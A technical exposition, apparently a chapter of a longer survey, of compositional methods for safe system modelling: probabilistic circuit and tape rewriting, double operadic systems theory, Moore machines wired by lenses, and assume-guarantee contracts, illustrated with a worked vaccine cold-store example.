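This program returns whether store B breaches, given that A did. It is equivalent to a single coin flip with a probability of about 0.17, and completeness guarantees that rewriting can prove this equivalence.

Piedeleu and colleagues translate programs into circuits of logic gates, copies, discards and coin flips. Their first theorem covers circuits without conditioning. Its most important law expresses Bayesian inversion as a rewriting rule. Under this law, one can sample two truth values from their joint distribution in either order, with suitably adjusted probabilities.

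The completeness proof rewrites any circuit into a normal form. For a circuit with one output, the normal form is a table of the output's probabilities, one for each combination of input values. For a circuit with more outputs, the normal form adds them one at a time, each conditional on the earlier ones. A convention fixes the conditional probabilities that would otherwise be arbitrary because the case has probability zero, so circuits with the same meaning reach the same normal form.

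The second theorem adds conditioning, through a gate that passes on the value of two wires if they agree and gives the run zero weight if they don't. Suppose the first wire is true with probability p₀, and the second is true with probability p₁ if the first is true and p₂ if it isn't. A law replaces the gate and both wires by a single coin that comes up true with probability

p₀p₁ / (p₀p₁ + (1 − p₀)(1 − p₂)).

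One of the paper's examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin, which is to toss it twice, start again if the tosses match, and otherwise keep the first. This amounts to requiring the first toss to equal the opposite of the second. If the coin has bias p, then p₀ = p and p₁ = p₂ = 1 − p, and the formula gives p(1 − p) / (2p(1 − p)) = ½, whatever the bias.

In this second theorem, two circuits count as equal if their weights differ only by a positive factor that is the same for every input. Rescaling the weights separately for each input would be unsound. For example, a component that receives x, observes that "x or a fair coin" is true, and returns true would then count as equal to a component that always returns true. But if x is true with probability 0.1 beforehand, the first component raises this to 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18, while the second leaves it at 0.1.

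Ignoring even a single overall factor discards information that matters for safety. The factor includes the probability of the evidence, and the previous section showed that small modelling errors can grow in inverse proportion to that probability. Two programs can be equal under these laws even if one conditions on a common event and the other on a very rare one.

### Tape diagrams

Tape diagrams keep that probability. In a string diagram, parallel wires carry values that exist together. A tape diagram adds a second kind of parallel composition, written ⊕, for alternatives, only one of which happens. Each tape contains an ordinary string diagram, and a tape can split into two branches, one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p.

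Circuits and tapes behave differently when a branch contains an impossible observation. A circuit that chooses between two components with a coin runs both and then selects one output, so if one component always fails, the whole circuit always fails. A tape runs only the chosen branch, so the other component still produces its result when the coin selects it.

Bonchi and Cioffo (2026), in *Tapes as Stochastic Matrices of String Diagrams*, prove that each tape corresponds to a matrix whose entries are probability distributions over string diagrams, with total weight at most 1. They use this to give a shorter proof of completeness for circuits without conditioning. The proof uses the laws of Boolean circuits, the general laws of tapes and one additional axiom.

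Bonchi and Cioffo (2026) later added conditioning without rescaling in *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes*. They first found complete laws for circuits that may fail but contain no randomness, then extended these laws to tapes. To compare two probabilistic circuits, one encodes both as tapes and applies the extended laws. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme partly funded both papers.

One of the new laws is an implication instead of an equation. If two tapes are equal after their weights are multiplied by the same p > 0, then the original tapes are equal. The completeness proof uses this law to reason by cases. It scales a component with n inputs by 1/2ⁿ, splits it into one case for each combination of inputs, compares the cases and then cancels the factor. A program that only replaces equal parts could not do this cancellation.

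| Result | What it covers | When two diagrams count as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Piedeleu and colleagues, first theorem | Circuits without conditioning | Same output distribution for every input |
| Piedeleu and colleagues, second theorem | Circuits with conditioning | Same weights up to one positive factor |
| Bonchi and Cioffo, matrices paper | Circuits without conditioning, encoded as tapes | Same output distribution for every input |
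| Bonchi and Cioffo, completeness paper | Tapes, and circuits encoded as tapes, with conditioning | Exactly the same weights |

### From complete laws to a usable language

The two-store program uses breach probabilities calculated beforehand. The model behind them, with exponentially distributed cuts and a differential equation for the temperature, is outside the Gaussian category and all four theorems, which cover only finite sets of values. Fritz expected that combining finite and Gaussian variables would not be difficult, but had not done it. Markov categories exist for general continuous variables, but the four theorems don't give a complete set of laws for them.

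A modeller could divide the temperature into finitely many ranges and give each range its own wire, with exactly one wire true at a time. Piedeleu and colleagues describe this encoding and point out that it does not respect parallel composition. A temperature with 12 ranges and a cut length with 10 take 22 wires when encoded separately, but 120 when encoded as one variable.

Markov categories also have limited support for time. They can represent a stochastic process as a sequence of ever longer histories, with maps that forget the latest value. However, Fritz notes that without extra structure the theory cannot express time itself, including operations such as shifting a process by an hour. It also lacks feedback loops, which a model of a thermostat needs. A modeller can unroll the loop into one copy of the diagram per time step, but a proof about 60 steps then does not cover later ones.

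Repetition in programs is closer to being supported. Bonchi and Cioffo propose adding loops to tapes, which would let a program repeat a step until some condition holds. They consider the extension technically feasible and hope it will lead to a proof rule for loops, but leave it to future work. Zar and Caesar, the verification tools from the previous section, already handle such loops for discrete programs.

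Completeness means that every true equation between diagrams can be proved by rewriting, but automating the search for a proof is still hard. The normal form lists a probability for each combination of inputs, so a diagram with 20 binary inputs needs 1,048,576 entries. Shorter proofs often exist, but a tool would have to find them, and even for ordinary logic circuits no known method decides equivalence quickly in every case.

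Software exists for parts of this work. DisCoPy, a Python library, lets users build string diagrams and evaluate them with a chosen functor. Dice, the language whose syntax Piedeleu and colleagues follow closely, computes exact answers for discrete programs, so an engineer who only wants the 0.17 can get it without rewriting any diagrams. Rewriting is more useful for components with open inputs. If an engineer can use the laws to prove that a simplified model of the cooling unit equals the detailed one, either can replace the other inside any larger model in the language.

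## One mathematical framework for joining all kinds of systems

Markov categories have laws for randomness but no built-in feedback, so they can't directly describe a thermostat that reads the store's temperature and switches the cooling on and off. Other fields have their own diagrams for systems that change over time, and their own rules for building large diagrams from small ones. Epidemiologists draw populations and the flows between them, chemists draw reaction networks, and control engineers draw boxes that exchange signals. A group of category theorists that includes David Spivak, John Baez, Evan Patterson, Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers wants a single theory of joining systems that covers all these kinds of diagram.

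A mathematical theory of joining systems can leave the definition of "system" open. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, write that no one can quite agree on what a system is, "and they shouldn't have to". A modeller chooses what counts as a system, what its interface contains, how interfaces may connect and what system results from connecting them. Since a system affects its surroundings only through its interface, anyone who joins it to other systems can ignore its internals. If the modeller's choices obey a short list of laws, every theorem that follows from those laws applies to them. In slides from 2025, Myers claims that this works for "any kind of system".

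### Sharing a quantity

One way to join two models is to declare that a quantity in one is the same as a quantity in the other. Petri nets are a simple case. A Petri net has places, which hold amounts of something, and transitions, which use up amounts from some places and add to others. Here are two nets about an epidemic, with S for people who can catch the disease, I for infected people and R for recovered people:

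```
infection:   S + I → I + I     at rate βSI
recovery:    I → R             at rate γI
```

The rates follow the mass-action rule, under which a transition's rate is proportional to the product of the amounts it uses. Taken alone, the first net has the equations dS/dt = −βSI and dI/dt = βSI. The second has dI/dt = −γI and dR/dt = γI. If the modeller identifies the two places called I, the contributions to I add up:

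dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

This resembles a Modelica connection, where the potentials become equal and the flows balance. Suppose β = 0.0005 and γ = 0.25 per day, with 990 people in S and 10 in I. Then 4.95 people per day catch the disease and 2.5 recover, so the number of infected people grows by 2.45 per day. It keeps growing as long as S is above γ/β = 500. Neither net has this threshold alone, since the number of infected people can't fall in the first or rise in the second.

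To specify which places other models may share, the modeller gives the net P two sets of ports, X and Y, and maps each port to a place:

X → P ← Y.

Two maps into the same object form a cospan. This one is a structured cospan because X and Y are plain sets, while P has the structure of a net. To join P to another net Q along Y, we combine the places and transitions of both into a single net, then merge two places whenever the same port points to both. Category theorists call this construction a pushout. In the epidemic example, a single port points to place I in each net, so the four places become three.

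The same construction joins circuit diagrams at their terminals and stock-flow diagrams, which epidemiologists use, at their stocks. It doesn't check that the joined quantities mean the same thing, so it allows two nets to be joined at I even if I counts everyone who carries the virus in one net and only people with symptoms in the other.

LocalCharts' *Foam diagrams* distinguishes this gluing of diagrams, called port-plugging, from variable sharing in the sense of the control theorist Jan Willems, though many researchers call both variable sharing. For Willems, a system is a set of permitted trajectories, and joining two systems keeps only the combinations of trajectories that agree on the shared variables. The sets of trajectories that gave Modelica's equations their meaning combine this way.

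### Sending outputs to inputs

A thermostat and a room affect each other through directed signals. In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) model such components as Moore machines. A Moore machine has a set X of states, a view function v: X → O that gives the output for each state, and an update function u: X × A → X that gives the next state from the current state and an input in A.

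For the vaccine store, let each step last half an hour. The room's state and output are both its temperature T. Its inputs are the thermostat's signal q and the mains supply m, each 0 or 1, and the cooling runs only when both are 1. Approximating the heat equation by assuming that the rate of change stays constant during each step gives

next T = T + 0.5 × (0.1(25 − T) − 3qm) = 0.95T + 1.25 − 1.5qm.

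The thermostat's state q is also its output, and its input is a temperature reading r. The state becomes 1 if r is at least 6 °C, becomes 0 if r is at most 4 °C, and otherwise stays the same.

A wiring diagram shows that the room's output goes to the thermostat, the thermostat's output goes back to the room, and the mains supply comes from outside. In mathematical form, this wiring is a lens, which has an outward map w and an inward map w♯:

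w(T, q) = T

w♯((T, q), m) = ((q, m), T).

The outward map selects what the surroundings can observe. The inward map determines what each machine receives, which is (q, m) for the room and T for the thermostat. A Moore machine is also a lens, with v as its outward map and u as its inward map. Capucci and Myers credit Spivak, Christina Vasilakopoulou and their collaborators with this approach, which joins machines by composing lenses.

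To join the machines, first put them side by side, so that their combined state is the pair (T, q). Then compose with the wiring:

view: x ↦ w(v(x))

update: (x, a) ↦ u(x, w♯(v(x), a)).

Suppose the store is at 6 °C with the thermostat at 0 and the mains on. One step goes as follows.

1. The view functions give the outputs (6, 0).
2. The outward map passes 6 to the surroundings, where an alarm could read it.
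3. The inward map sends (0, 1) to the room and 6 to the thermostat.
4. The room warms to 6.95 °C and the thermostat switches to 1.

Substituting the functions gives the update of the whole store. From (T, q) with mains supply m, it moves to the temperature 0.95T + 1.25 − 1.5qm, and the thermostat applies its rule to T. Starting from 5 °C with the thermostat at 0, the first two hours are:

| Hours | Temperature with the mains on | Thermostat | Temperature in a power cut |
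|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 °C | 0 | 5.00 °C |
| 0.5 | 6.00 °C | 0 | 6.00 °C |
| 1 | 6.95 °C | 1 | 6.95 °C |
| 1.5 | 6.35 °C | 1 | 7.85 °C |
| 2 | 5.78 °C | 1 | 8.71 °C |

In the power cut, the store passes 8 °C between 1.5 and 2 hours, which agrees with the exact answer of 1.63.

A Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, so no value in a loop can depend on itself within the same step. Any wiring of Moore machines therefore defines a new Moore machine, even with feedback. But each thermostat reading takes a step to have an effect. With half-hour steps and the mains on, the store never exceeds 7.9 °C. With hourly steps, a store at 5.9 °C with the cooling off goes to 7.8 °C and then 9.5 °C before the cooling starts. This overshoot is a real danger if the thermostat works that slowly. Otherwise, it is an error caused by the choice of step.

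The joined store can now be a component of a hospital model. Composition of lenses is associative, so the modeller gets the same model whether they wire the store first or wire every part of the hospital at once.

### One wiring rule for several kinds of machine

In the formula for the joined update, the wiring supplies the input to u and leaves its result alone. Capucci and Myers therefore allow the result to be something other than a next state. For each state x they specify a set of possible changes, and the update function selects one of them. (They write this set as TₓX, where T has nothing to do with temperature.) The choice of this set determines the kind of machine, as the room shows when it is at 5 °C without cooling:

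| Kind of machine | What counts as a change | The change for the room |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A next state | 6.0 °C after half an hour |
| Nondeterministic | A set of possible next states | Any temperature from 6.0 to 6.5 °C, if the outside air is between 25 and 35 °C |
| Stochastic | A probability distribution over next states | 6.0 or 6.5 °C with equal probability, if the outside air is equally likely to be at 25 or 35 °C |
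| Differential equation | A rate of change | 2 degrees per hour |

These are generalized Moore machines. Capucci and Myers also let the available inputs depend on the output. For example, a door whose output is "locked" doesn't need a response to the input "push".

The same lens can describe the wiring for all four kinds of system, but the rule for placing two systems side by side depends on their kind. This rule combines a change in each system into a single change of the pair. For deterministic machines and differential equations, it keeps both changes. For nondeterministic machines, it allows every combination of the two machines' possible changes. For stochastic machines, it multiplies the probabilities, which makes the two results independent.

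This last rule can produce an unsafe model. If two stores share weather, the rule understates the chance that both have a hot day, just as treating one grid as two understated the risk of a joint failure. The nondeterministic model includes every combination that can occur, along with some that can't, such as one store having a hot day while the other has a mild one. To correct the stochastic model, the modeller can make the weather a third machine and wire its output to both stores.

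### Maps between systems

Researchers had mostly used two kinds of algebra for joining systems. In one, the wirings form an operad, a collection of operations that each combine several systems into one and can be nested. In the other, each system is a morphism from an input interface to an output interface, as in the string diagrams of earlier sections. Libkind and Myers object that both leave out maps between systems.

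A map between two deterministic machines sends states to states, outputs to outputs and inputs to inputs in a way that respects the view and update functions. Such maps describe much of what people want to know about a system. For example, suppose a clock has the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, and moves to the next number at every tick. A map from the clock to the store assigns a state of the store to each tick, and each state must follow from the one before, so the map is exactly a run of the store, like those in the table above. A map from a machine with only one state gives a steady state, in which nothing changes.

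Baez and colleagues had already extended the operad approach with maps between systems, but only systems with the same interface. The clock and the store have different interfaces, so a run isn't one of these maps. Kenny Courser's 2020 thesis allows the interface to change, but Libkind and Myers point out that his systems need separate input and output interfaces and that his approach obscures the wiring pattern.

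Libkind and Myers's solution, the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), was funded by ARIA and uses double categories, which have two kinds of arrow between the same objects. In DOTS, the objects are interfaces. Arrows of the first kind are interactions, such as the store's wiring, and arrows of the second kind are maps between interfaces. Squares with two arrows of each kind as their sides record when a map is compatible with an interaction. Systems are attached to interfaces, and composing a system with an interaction gives a new system. Given a map for each part and a suitable square, the maps also compose into a map for the whole.

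Steady states show how the two directions work together. The room is steady at 25 °C without cooling and at −5 °C with constant cooling. The thermostat can stay at 1 for any reading above 4 °C, and at 0 for any reading below 6 °C. A steady state of the whole store is a combination of these states that agrees along the wires. With the mains on, constant cooling would require the thermostat to stay at 1 at −5 °C, and no cooling would require it to stay at 0 at 25 °C. Neither is possible, so the store has no steady state and must keep changing. In a permanent power cut, the only steady state is 25 °C with the thermostat at 1.

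This calculation uses each part's equations separately, and the same matching works for any wiring of deterministic machines or differential equations. Libkind and Myers plan to prove a general version for features that maps can represent, including runs and steady states. Myers has already worked out the idea in a book manuscript.

Maps can also represent simplifications, but for deterministic machines they must be exact. Suppose the room's temperature is rounded to whole degrees. Temperatures of 7.6 and 8.4 °C both round to 8. After half an hour without cooling they become 8.47 and 9.23 °C, which round to 8 and 9. The rounded state 8 therefore has no single next state, so rounding does not give a map.

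### Double theories

DOTS describes how systems join, but a modeller also needs a language for writing down an individual system. A double theory defines such a language. Topos Institute's *Cartesian Double Theories* (2023) defines a double theory as a small double category with products. A model of the theory is a particular kind of functor that maps the theory's objects to sets and one of its two kinds of arrow to sets of links.

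The simplest double theory has one object and no arrows except identities. A model therefore has one set of things and one set of links, where each link has a source and a target. It must also have an identity link for every thing and a way to combine links that meet end to end. Together these make up a category, so the models of this theory are exactly the categories.

Adding a second type of link, called "negative", gives a theory for causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show whether more of one thing leads to more or less of another. The theory contains the equation "negative, then negative = positive", so if foxes have a negative effect on rabbits and rabbits on grass, the combined link from foxes to grass is positive. Theories can also have operations with several inputs. The slides for the *Second Virtual Workshop on Double Categories* give an example, a theory whose models are the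 monoidal categories behind string diagrams.

Tim Hosgood argued on the Topos Institute blog in 2025 that one particular strength of double theories is a clean separation of syntax from semantics. Someone can draw a causal loop diagram first and choose its equations later. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. A linear interpretation of their diagram is

dx/dt = −ay, dy/dt = bx,

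while the Lotka–Volterra interpretation, which adds natural rates of growth and decline, is

dx/dt = x(g − ay), dy/dt = y(bx − d).

The number of prey can fall below zero in the linear version but not in the second version, because there the rate of change shrinks to zero as x does.

To build large models from small ones, Owen Lynch developed a type theory called DoubleTT. Patterson (2026), in *0002 DoubleTT*, describes it as a language for specifying models of double theories and joining them by identifying objects. In a slightly simplified version of its notation, the food chain looks like this:

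```
type PredatorPrey := [
  prey     : Species,
  predator : Species,
  feeds    : Positive[prey, predator],
  eats     : Negative[predator, prey]
]

type FoodChain := [
  rabbits : Species,
  lower   : PredatorPrey & [ .predator := rabbits ],
  upper   : PredatorPrey & [ .prey := rabbits ]
]
```

The second type contains two copies of the first. The rabbits are the predators in the lower copy and the prey in the upper one, so the food chain has three species. This is the pushout from the epidemic example, written as text that a program can check.

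The modelling software CatColab already supports this, although its January 2026 release did so only for the simplest theories, such as the one for signed links. Petri nets need a more complex theory, because a transition like S + I → I + I has several inputs. On the online discussion forum *Category Theory*, Carlson (2025) describes modal double theories as CatColab's main approach to operations with several inputs.

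Topos Institute's *Our Summer Research Associates in 2026* (2026) lists Bryce Goldman's tasks as implementing a language for specifying modal theories and refining the DoubleTT software with a type theory for virtual double categories. In a virtual double category, a chain of links need not have a composite, so a program can work with the chain without constructing a single link to represent it. Goldman published *A Type Theory for Virtual Double Theories* on the Topos Institute blog in October 2026. A related talk abstract, Topos Institute's *A uniform type theory for internal languages of categorical structures* (2026), proposes one type theory that would supply notations for many kinds of category, including Markov categories. Mathematicians usually design a separate notation for each kind. The abstract describes the work as preliminary.

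Hosgood also explains that every double theory gives rise to a DOTS, in which the systems are models with a chosen boundary and are joined by gluing. DOTS is more flexible, since it covers systems that don't resemble categories and allows more kinds of connection. This flexibility matters for physical models. Patterson (2026), in *0001 Set-theoretic models of double theories*, concedes that many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, "cannot be usefully seen as categories", and proposes extending CatColab with models that are merely sets with some structure.

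### What each kind of system still needs

The general theory guarantees that joining behaves consistently, but someone has to supply the specifics for each new kind of machine. For a generalized Moore machine, that means defining the possible changes and how to pair them, then proving that both definitions satisfy the required laws. To prove safety properties, Capucci and Myers also need a rule for deciding when a change is safe. If the change is a set of next states, the natural rule is that every state in it must be safe, while for a distribution the modeller might accept a small probability of harm. The theory doesn't determine which rule to use or provide an algorithm for finding a proof.

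Worked examples are also scarce. In slides on building systems theories from logic, Nachmany (2026) lists, as one of the next steps, collecting specific certificates for specific Moore machines and showing that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the desired property.

Some properties of a whole system don't come directly from the same properties of its parts. Tony Wehbe gives an example on the Topos Institute blog (2026). It concerns attractors, which are sets of states that a system approaches from nearby and then never leaves. Two separate systems follow

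dx/dt = x(1 − x), dy/dt = y(1 − y),

with both x and y between 0 and 1. Each system's non-empty attractors are the point 1 and the whole interval. Together, the two systems move around a square. Pairing their attractors gives the top edge, the right edge, the top right corner and the whole square. But the top and right edges together form another attractor, which isn't a pair of attractors of the parts. In this continuous example, taking unions of the pairs recovers everything that is missing. Wehbe notes that for systems that move in discrete steps, unions may not be enough. These two systems don't even interact, and he leaves interacting ones to later work.

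Libkind and Myers acknowledge that the behaviour of the parts doesn't always determine the behaviour of the whole. When it doesn't, they suggest deriving as much as possible and then studying the difference.

Each systems theory fixes one notion of system, and its interactions join only systems of that kind. This is a problem for models that combine different kinds, such as the vaccine store, where the room follows a differential equation but the thermostat has two separate states. In the theory of differential equations, each thermostat state would be an isolated point, where the only possible rate of change is zero, so the thermostat could never switch.

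Using half-hour steps avoided this because it translated the room into a deterministic machine before joining it to the thermostat. For models made only of differential equations, this translation respects wiring, so discretizing the parts and then joining them gives the same result as joining the parts and then discretizing the whole. It introduces a numerical error, which is 0.07 degrees after a 1.5-hour power cut. Solving each part exactly over half an hour would not respect wiring, because each part would hold its inputs fixed while the other parts changed. Holding inputs fixed in this way also caused the errors in co-simulation.

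Libkind's work on resource sharing machines addresses a different mixture, in which some parts share quantities and others exchange signals. Baez (2026) says in *Category Theory* that Libkind unified these two ways of joining systems and applied the result to stock-flow diagrams. An epidemic model could then share its populations with a model of a second disease while receiving a signal from the vaccine store giving the number of usable doses.

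Translations between other kinds of machine can lose information. Replacing each next state with a set containing only that state turns a deterministic machine into a nondeterministic one. Keeping the possible outcomes but dropping their probabilities turns a stochastic machine into a nondeterministic one. Suppose the manager knows the probabilities of power cuts but only a range for the outside temperature. The manager can translate both models into nondeterministic machines and join them, but can no longer use the result to calculate the probability that the store's temperature exceeds 8 °C.

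## Contracts: composing guarantees about parts

To wire two machines together by the rules of the previous section, a modeller needs the states and update function of each. The manufacturer of a vaccine store may want to keep these secret, and they may change with the next version of the product. A contract states only what a component guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. Engineers can prove a property of a whole system from the contracts of its parts, and the proof still holds when a supplier changes a part, provided the new part meets the same contract.

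Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, describe how a company can use contracts to divide work with a supplier. The company splits its product's specification into two contracts and proves that any components meeting them will together meet the specification. It builds one component itself and orders the other from the supplier, who needs to see only the contract for that component. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) had already proposed contracts to let separate teams design parts of a system in parallel. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out a general theory that covers many earlier kinds of contract. Its examples are the requirements for a parking garage and the timing of software in cars.

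### A contract for the vaccine store

A behaviour is one complete history of all the variables in a model. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of behaviours, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A component is also a set of behaviours, and joining two components keeps only the behaviours that belong to both. A component M implements the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every behaviour of M that satisfies the assumption also satisfies the guarantee.

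The proof about 1.5-hour power cuts suggests a contract for the store. It would guarantee a temperature of at most 8 °C, assuming that the outside air is at most 25 °C, that no cut lasts longer than 1.5 hours, and that the store is at 5 °C or below when each cut starts. The last assumption needs to be replaced with one about the power supply, because it is about the store itself and no electricity supplier can promise it.

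A 1.5-hour cut that starts at 5 °C ends at 25 − 20e^(−0.15) ≈ 7.79 °C. When the cooling restarts, the store follows

dT/dt = 0.1(25 − T) − 3 = −0.1(T + 5),

so T + 5 shrinks exponentially. It falls from 12.79 to 10 in 10 ln 1.279 ≈ 2.46 hours, which brings the store back to 5 °C. The supplier therefore has to promise that cuts last at most 1.5 hours and that at least 2.5 hours of power separate one cut from the next. If the store starts at 5 °C, it is ready for the first cut, and each recovery makes it ready for the next. With only one hour between cuts, the second would start at 6.6 °C and end at 9.1 °C.

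This calculation also assumes that the unit cools without a break until the store reaches 5 °C and then keeps it there. The thermostat in the previous section let the store reach 6.95 °C with the mains on. A 1.5-hour power cut starting at that temperature would end at about 9.5 °C, so the manufacturer of this store needs a thermostat with lower settings.

### Saturated contracts and refinement

Let P be the set of behaviours in which the power supply meets this guarantee, W the set in which the outside air never exceeds 25 °C, and K the set in which the store never exceeds 8 °C. The store's contract is then (P ∩ W, K).

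The guarantee K is stronger than what the store has to deliver, because the contract requires nothing on a hot day or after a long cut. The saturated form replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains every behaviour outside A. Here the saturated guarantee is K ∪ ¬(P ∩ W). Saturation doesn't change which components implement the contract. Contracts with the same implementations and environments have the same saturated form, so engineers can compare contracts by comparing sets.

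A contract (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′, with both contracts in saturated form. The refining contract assumes no more than the original and guarantees at least as much. For example, a store that tolerates two-hour cuts and stays below 7 °C refines the original, so the hospital can install it without changing the proof. The specialized SysML requirement is not a refinement by this definition, because it adds an assumption about the weather.

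### Composition

Incer and colleagues credit Benveniste and colleagues' monograph with a formula for composing two saturated contracts:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The composite contract's guarantee combines the guarantees of both parts. Its assumption starts from both parts' assumptions, and adding the complement of the combined guarantee removes requirements that the parts already meet for each other.

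Suppose the power supply guarantees P and assumes nothing, so A₁ contains every behaviour and G₁ = P. For the store, A₂ = P ∩ W and G₂ = K ∪ ¬(P ∩ W). The formulas simplify to

G = P ∩ (K ∪ ¬W)

A = W ∪ ¬P.

The supply always delivers P, so ¬P never occurs. The only remaining assumption is about the weather, and the parts jointly guarantee that the store stays at or below 8 °C if the outside air stays at or below 25 °C.

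Contracts can also reveal the failure from the opening section, in which two stores pass their tests separately but overload a shared generator. Suppose the generator guarantees P only if total demand is at most 3 kW, and each store guarantees that it draws at most 2 kW. Together the stores may draw up to 4 kW, so the engineers learn before connecting anything that they can't discharge the generator's assumption.

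Incer and colleagues note that composition respects refinement. If a new part's contract refines the old one, the new system's contract refines the old system's contract. They also list operations for other tasks, which have these formulas for saturated contracts:

| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of C₁ and C₂ | A₁ ∪ A₂ | G₁ ∩ G₂ | One component must meet two contracts, each whenever its own assumption holds |
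| Merging of C₁ and C₂ | A₁ ∩ A₂ | (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂) | One component must deliver both guarantees when both assumptions hold |
| Quotient of C by C₁ | A ∩ G₁ | (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁) | Part of a system exists, and its designers need a contract for the rest |

For example, conjunction would combine a pharmacist's contract about temperature with an electrician's contract about demand if both described the same store. The quotient gives what the hospital, having bought the store, should require of the electricity supplier. The hospital wants 8 °C whenever the outside air is at most 25 °C, so C = (W, K ∪ ¬W). Dividing by the store's contract gives the guarantee P ∪ ¬W. The supplier therefore has to deliver P on any site where the air stays at or below 25 °C, but has no obligation under the hospital's specification in hotter weather.

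### When two promises depend on each other

Suppose now that the generator guarantees P if demand stays within its limit, a condition called L. The store guarantees L if P holds. This guarantee depends on P because after a long cut the store's compressor starts at full power and overloads the generator. These two contracts don't ensure that P and L hold, because an overload can cause a long cut, which causes another overload, and so on. Both components still satisfy their contracts in that case, since their assumptions are false.

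The composition formula does not contain this mistake. The saturated guarantees are P ∪ ¬L and L ∪ ¬P, and their intersection is the set where P and L both hold or neither does. Concluding that both hold is unsound because it ignores the case where neither does.

The argument becomes valid if each component meets its guarantee at the start, and if its guarantee holds up to the next step whenever its assumption has held up to the current one. Neither component can then be the first to fail, because each failure would require an earlier failure by the other. By induction, both guarantees hold forever. A component can satisfy this stronger contract if its output responds to its input only after a delay, or if its output depends only on its current state, as in a Moore machine. The stronger contract also rules out a case that the version about complete histories allows, in which a store overheats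 on Monday but still satisfies its contract because the power supply violates its guarantee on Friday.

This repair works for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, but not for liveness properties. Suppose the generator's contract guarantees that it eventually starts if the store eventually requests power, and the store's contract guarantees that it eventually requests power if the generator eventually starts. Both can wait forever without violating either contract, whatever the delays.

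Stability needs its own argument. Consider two systems that each receive the other's state as an input:

dx/dt = −x + 2y

dy/dt = −y + 2x.

If y is zero, x decays to zero, and if y stays bounded, so does x. The same is true with x and y exchanged. But adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = x + y, so the sum grows exponentially. Starting from x = y = 1, both exceed 148 after five units of time.

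Contracts show why the parts don't fit together. If the first system assumes |y| ≤ b, it can guarantee only |x| ≤ 2b. From that bound, the second system can guarantee only |y| ≤ 4b, which is weaker than the first system's assumption for every positive b. If the coefficients were ½ instead of 2, the second system would guarantee |y| ≤ b/4, which satisfies the assumption.

### Certificates for machines and wirings

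Capucci and Myers turn this kind of reasoning into rules for the Moore machines and lenses of the previous section. For a machine with update function u and view function v, let φ be true of the safe states, α of the acceptable inputs and γ of the outputs that the machine promises. The machine has a certificate if

φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

A machine that starts in a safe state then stays safe as long as its inputs are acceptable, and its outputs keep the promise.

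The wiring has its own certificate. Let α_in and γ_in combine the assumptions and guarantees of all the machines inside, and let α_out and γ_out be the contract for the whole. The wiring's outward map w and inward map w♯ must satisfy

γ_in(o) and α_out(a) together imply α_in(w♯(o, a))

γ_in(o) implies γ_out(w(o)).

Therefore, the inner guarantees and the outer assumption have to ensure every input that the machines need, and the inner guarantees have to imply the outer one. (In the general version, the acceptable inputs can also depend on the current output.)

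Under the composition rule, the joined machine has a certificate if the wiring and every machine have one. Its safe states are those in which every part is safe. Suppose every part is safe now. Their outputs then satisfy their guarantees, so the wiring delivers acceptable inputs, and the update functions lead to safe states. This argument holds even with feedback because the outputs depend only on the current states. The hospital can check the wiring while each supplier checks its own machine, and when one supplier changes its machine, only that machine needs a new check.

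Suppose two stores share a wall, and each loses or gains heat through it at the same rate as through its outer walls. With half-hour steps and the power on, a store at T next to a store at T′ moves to 0.9T + 0.05T′ − 0.25. The safe states are those at or below 8 °C, and each store assumes that its neighbour is also in a safe state and that the power is on. From a safe state, the next temperature is then at most 7.2 + 0.4 − 0.25 = 7.35 °C, which gives each machine a certificate. The wiring sends each store's temperature to the other, so each guarantee supplies the other's assumption about its neighbour. The rule then proves that both stores stay at or below 8 °C while the power is on, even though each store's proof relies on an assumption about the other.

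Power cuts need a more detailed state. For a single store, let k count the half-hours since the cut began, and take the safe states to be those with T ≤ 5 + k. The next temperature is at most

0.95(5 + k) + 1.25 = 6 + 0.95k,

which is no more than 5 + (k + 1). After three steps the limit is 8 °C, as in the original proof about 1.5-hour cuts.

The rule can't prove every true bound. With the mains on, the room and thermostat from the previous section never exceed 7.9 °C, because the thermostat is on if the room was warm at the last reading. The rule can't express this relation, since it describes safe states by one condition on the room and a separate condition on the thermostat. If the thermostat's condition allows it to be off, the room's condition has to allow for an unchecked rise towards 25 °C. If the thermostat's condition requires it to be on, the thermostat violates it when it switches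 off at 4 °C. To prove the bound, an engineer would have to treat the two as a single machine.

Under a further rule, if a detailed machine maps exactly onto a simpler one, a certificate for the simpler machine also covers the detailed one. For example, a store with an electricity meter maps onto the same store without the meter, so nobody has to repeat the temperature proof.

### From safe states to stable systems

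For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace true-or-false conditions with Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function φ measures how far a state is from an equilibrium, so it is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If φ always decreases as the system evolves, the system returns to equilibrium. Engineers can check that φ decreases from the differential equation without solving it.

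A system with inputs may not settle completely. Input-to-state stability allows the distance from equilibrium to have a part that fades over time and a part that depends on the largest input. To certify this property, φ, α and γ become functions with numerical values, and implications become inequalities:

α(a) ≥ dφ/dt + φ(x) − λ(φ(x))

φ(x) ≥ γ(v(x)).

Here x is the state, a is the input, and λ is an allowance called the slack. The slack must leave something over: r − λ(r) has to increase without limit as r does. A wiring has a certificate with slack κ if

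α_out(a) + κ(γ_in(o)) ≥ α_in(w♯(o, a))

γ_in(o) ≥ γ_out(w(o)).

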